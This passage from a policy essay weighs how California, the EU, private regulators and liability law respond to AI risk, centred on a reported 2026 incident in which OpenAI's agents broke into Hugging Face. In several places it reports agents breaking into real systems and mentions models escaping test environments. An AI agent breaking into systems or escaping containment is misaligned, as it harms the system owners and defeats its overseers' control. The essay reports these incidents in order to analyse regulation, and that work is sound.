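| 10 July 2026 | OpenAI's agents begin breaking into Hugging Face | 284 |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses its involvement | 295 |
| 10 August 2026 | A state official says the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold | 315 |
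| 18 September 2026 | CalMatters reports Newsom's order for new safety plans | 354 |
| 18 November 2026 | The state publishes its recommendations | 415 |
| 1 January 2028 | Normal start date for a law passed in 2027 | 824 |

The state took 120 days to get from OpenAI's disclosure to a set of recommendations. That is fast for a government, but the recommendations do not bind anyone. They would cut the deadline for reporting most incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Imminent catastrophic risks would keep their 24-hour deadline. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the other main proposals:

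- baseline safety standards set by the state for all AI companies
- compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment
- wider incident reporting
- verified plans for shutting models down, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor

All of these need legislation. Newsom had already signed two narrower bills and told agencies to speed up work on them. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws help create a supply of inspectors, and the November proposals would require developers to use them.

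Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would still not take effect until January 2028, 529 days after OpenAI's disclosure. At the current rate, time horizons would grow about 28-fold over those 529 days. An urgency bill can take effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs two-thirds of both houses.

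The state could have avoided some of this delay. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final act, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions each year from 2027, and the legislature has to pass any change. Legislators had a reason to keep control, since a regulator who can redefine a law's scope can extend it to companies they never voted to regulate. But they could have let a regulator adjust the technical thresholds and deadlines within fixed limits while keeping the larger choices for themselves.

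The September order also revived parts of SB 1047, a bill Newsom had vetoed that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The veto illustrates the evidence dilemma. In September 2024 the danger was mostly hypothetical, and a strict law might have targeted the wrong models. The state then waited 780 days before recommending a shutdown power, and by then agents from more than one company had broken into real systems. Requiring a working off switch early would probably have been worthwhile, because the burden would have been small even if the danger never arrived.

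Congress could also undo much of this by passing the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft bill, both of which would override some state laws. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum that states can exceed.

### Europe moves its deadlines

While California was trying to tighten its rules, the EU gave companies more time. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until the necessary technical standards and guidance were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest for hiring software and similar systems. Prabhakar and colleagues report that Regulation 2026/1744 later revised the timetable for several of these duties.

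The best argument for waiting is that companies could not know how to comply, because European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for the technical details. Enforcing a duty that nobody can interpret is unfair. But the delay rewards companies that did not prepare, and it leaves people with less protection in the meantime if a faulty system wrongly rejects them for a job. Legislators could have reduced the uncertainty by tying the start date to the standards in the original act, instead of reopening the law shortly before the rules were due to apply.

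The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for the most capable general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026, as planned. The Commission can also change the 10^25 compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The EU therefore needs a new law to change a date, but not to update the threshold, which is the number most likely to become obsolete. In California, the statute sets both the dates and the numbers, so changing either requires a new law.

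### Private regulators with public targets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would leave most of the updating to private companies. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they propose that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer covered would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. Governments would supervise the regulators and could withdraw the licence of any that missed the targets.

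A ministry struggles to match the salaries of AI companies and may need a new rule to replace an outdated test. A private regulator could match those salaries and change a test within days. Competition would reward the regulator that found a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety, and one regulator could serve developers in several countries. Officials would have to judge the results of a few regulators rather than the technical details of every model.

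Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. The threat of losing its licence is supposed to deter a regulator from being lenient, but it works only if officials find out about the leniency. In Europe, private bodies already certify many medical devices. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, approved the quality system of the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after PIP had sold the implants around the world for years.

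Targets are hard to enforce when catastrophes are rare. Suppose one regulator's developers have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's have a 0.1% chance. Over ten years, the first has a 90% chance of a clean record and the second a 99% chance. The government could not tell from their results which regulator was doing better until it was too late. It would have to set targets for more frequent events instead, such as models escaping from test environments, and would need full incident reports to measure them.

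Hadfield was one of four experts who advised on California's November recommendations, which use part of this idea. The state would set the baseline standards, and independent organisations would test whether developers met them. This is safer than letting private regulators write the rules, because the organisations would compete over how to check a model, not over how safe it has to be. But it would be somewhat slower, since the state would have to update the standards.

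### Suing after the harm

Adam Thierer and other supporters of "permissionless innovation" would mostly let people develop new technology without asking permission first. If it caused harm, courts, consumer protection agencies and product recalls would deal with it. This avoids the evidence dilemma almost entirely, because nobody has to predict which model or experiment will be dangerous. General duties of care apply to a new technology from the day it appears, and judges rule on the facts of actual cases. The people who know most about a product also have a financial reason to make it safe.

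Recent events in California give this argument some support. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in in the week of 16 November 2026, about four months after the company disclosed its involvement. Newsweek reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by failing to put proper safeguards and monitoring in place. An amended SB 53 would probably not apply until more than a year after the lawsuit was filed. However, a judgment in the case could take years.

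Liability is weakest for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is $100 million. It would refuse to pay $200 million for a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would save society five times its cost. Compulsory insurance would help, because insurers would have a financial reason to inspect the company, but few insurers would cover a pandemic in full.

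Victims may also be unable to recover undisputed losses. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in southern England and infected cattle nearby. Farmers who could not move or sell their healthy animals because of the resulting restrictions sued for their losses. The High Court rejected their claims in 2009 because English law rarely compensates people for purely financial losses caused by someone else's negligence. If a virus spread around the world, investigators might not even be able to identify the laboratory it came from.

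Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a partial solution for AI, in which courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents when the same conduct also risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. The Hugging Face break-in would be a natural test, since it did modest immediate damage but raised worries about what similar agents might do next. To set the damages, though, a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, which would require much of the evidence that a regulator lacks today.
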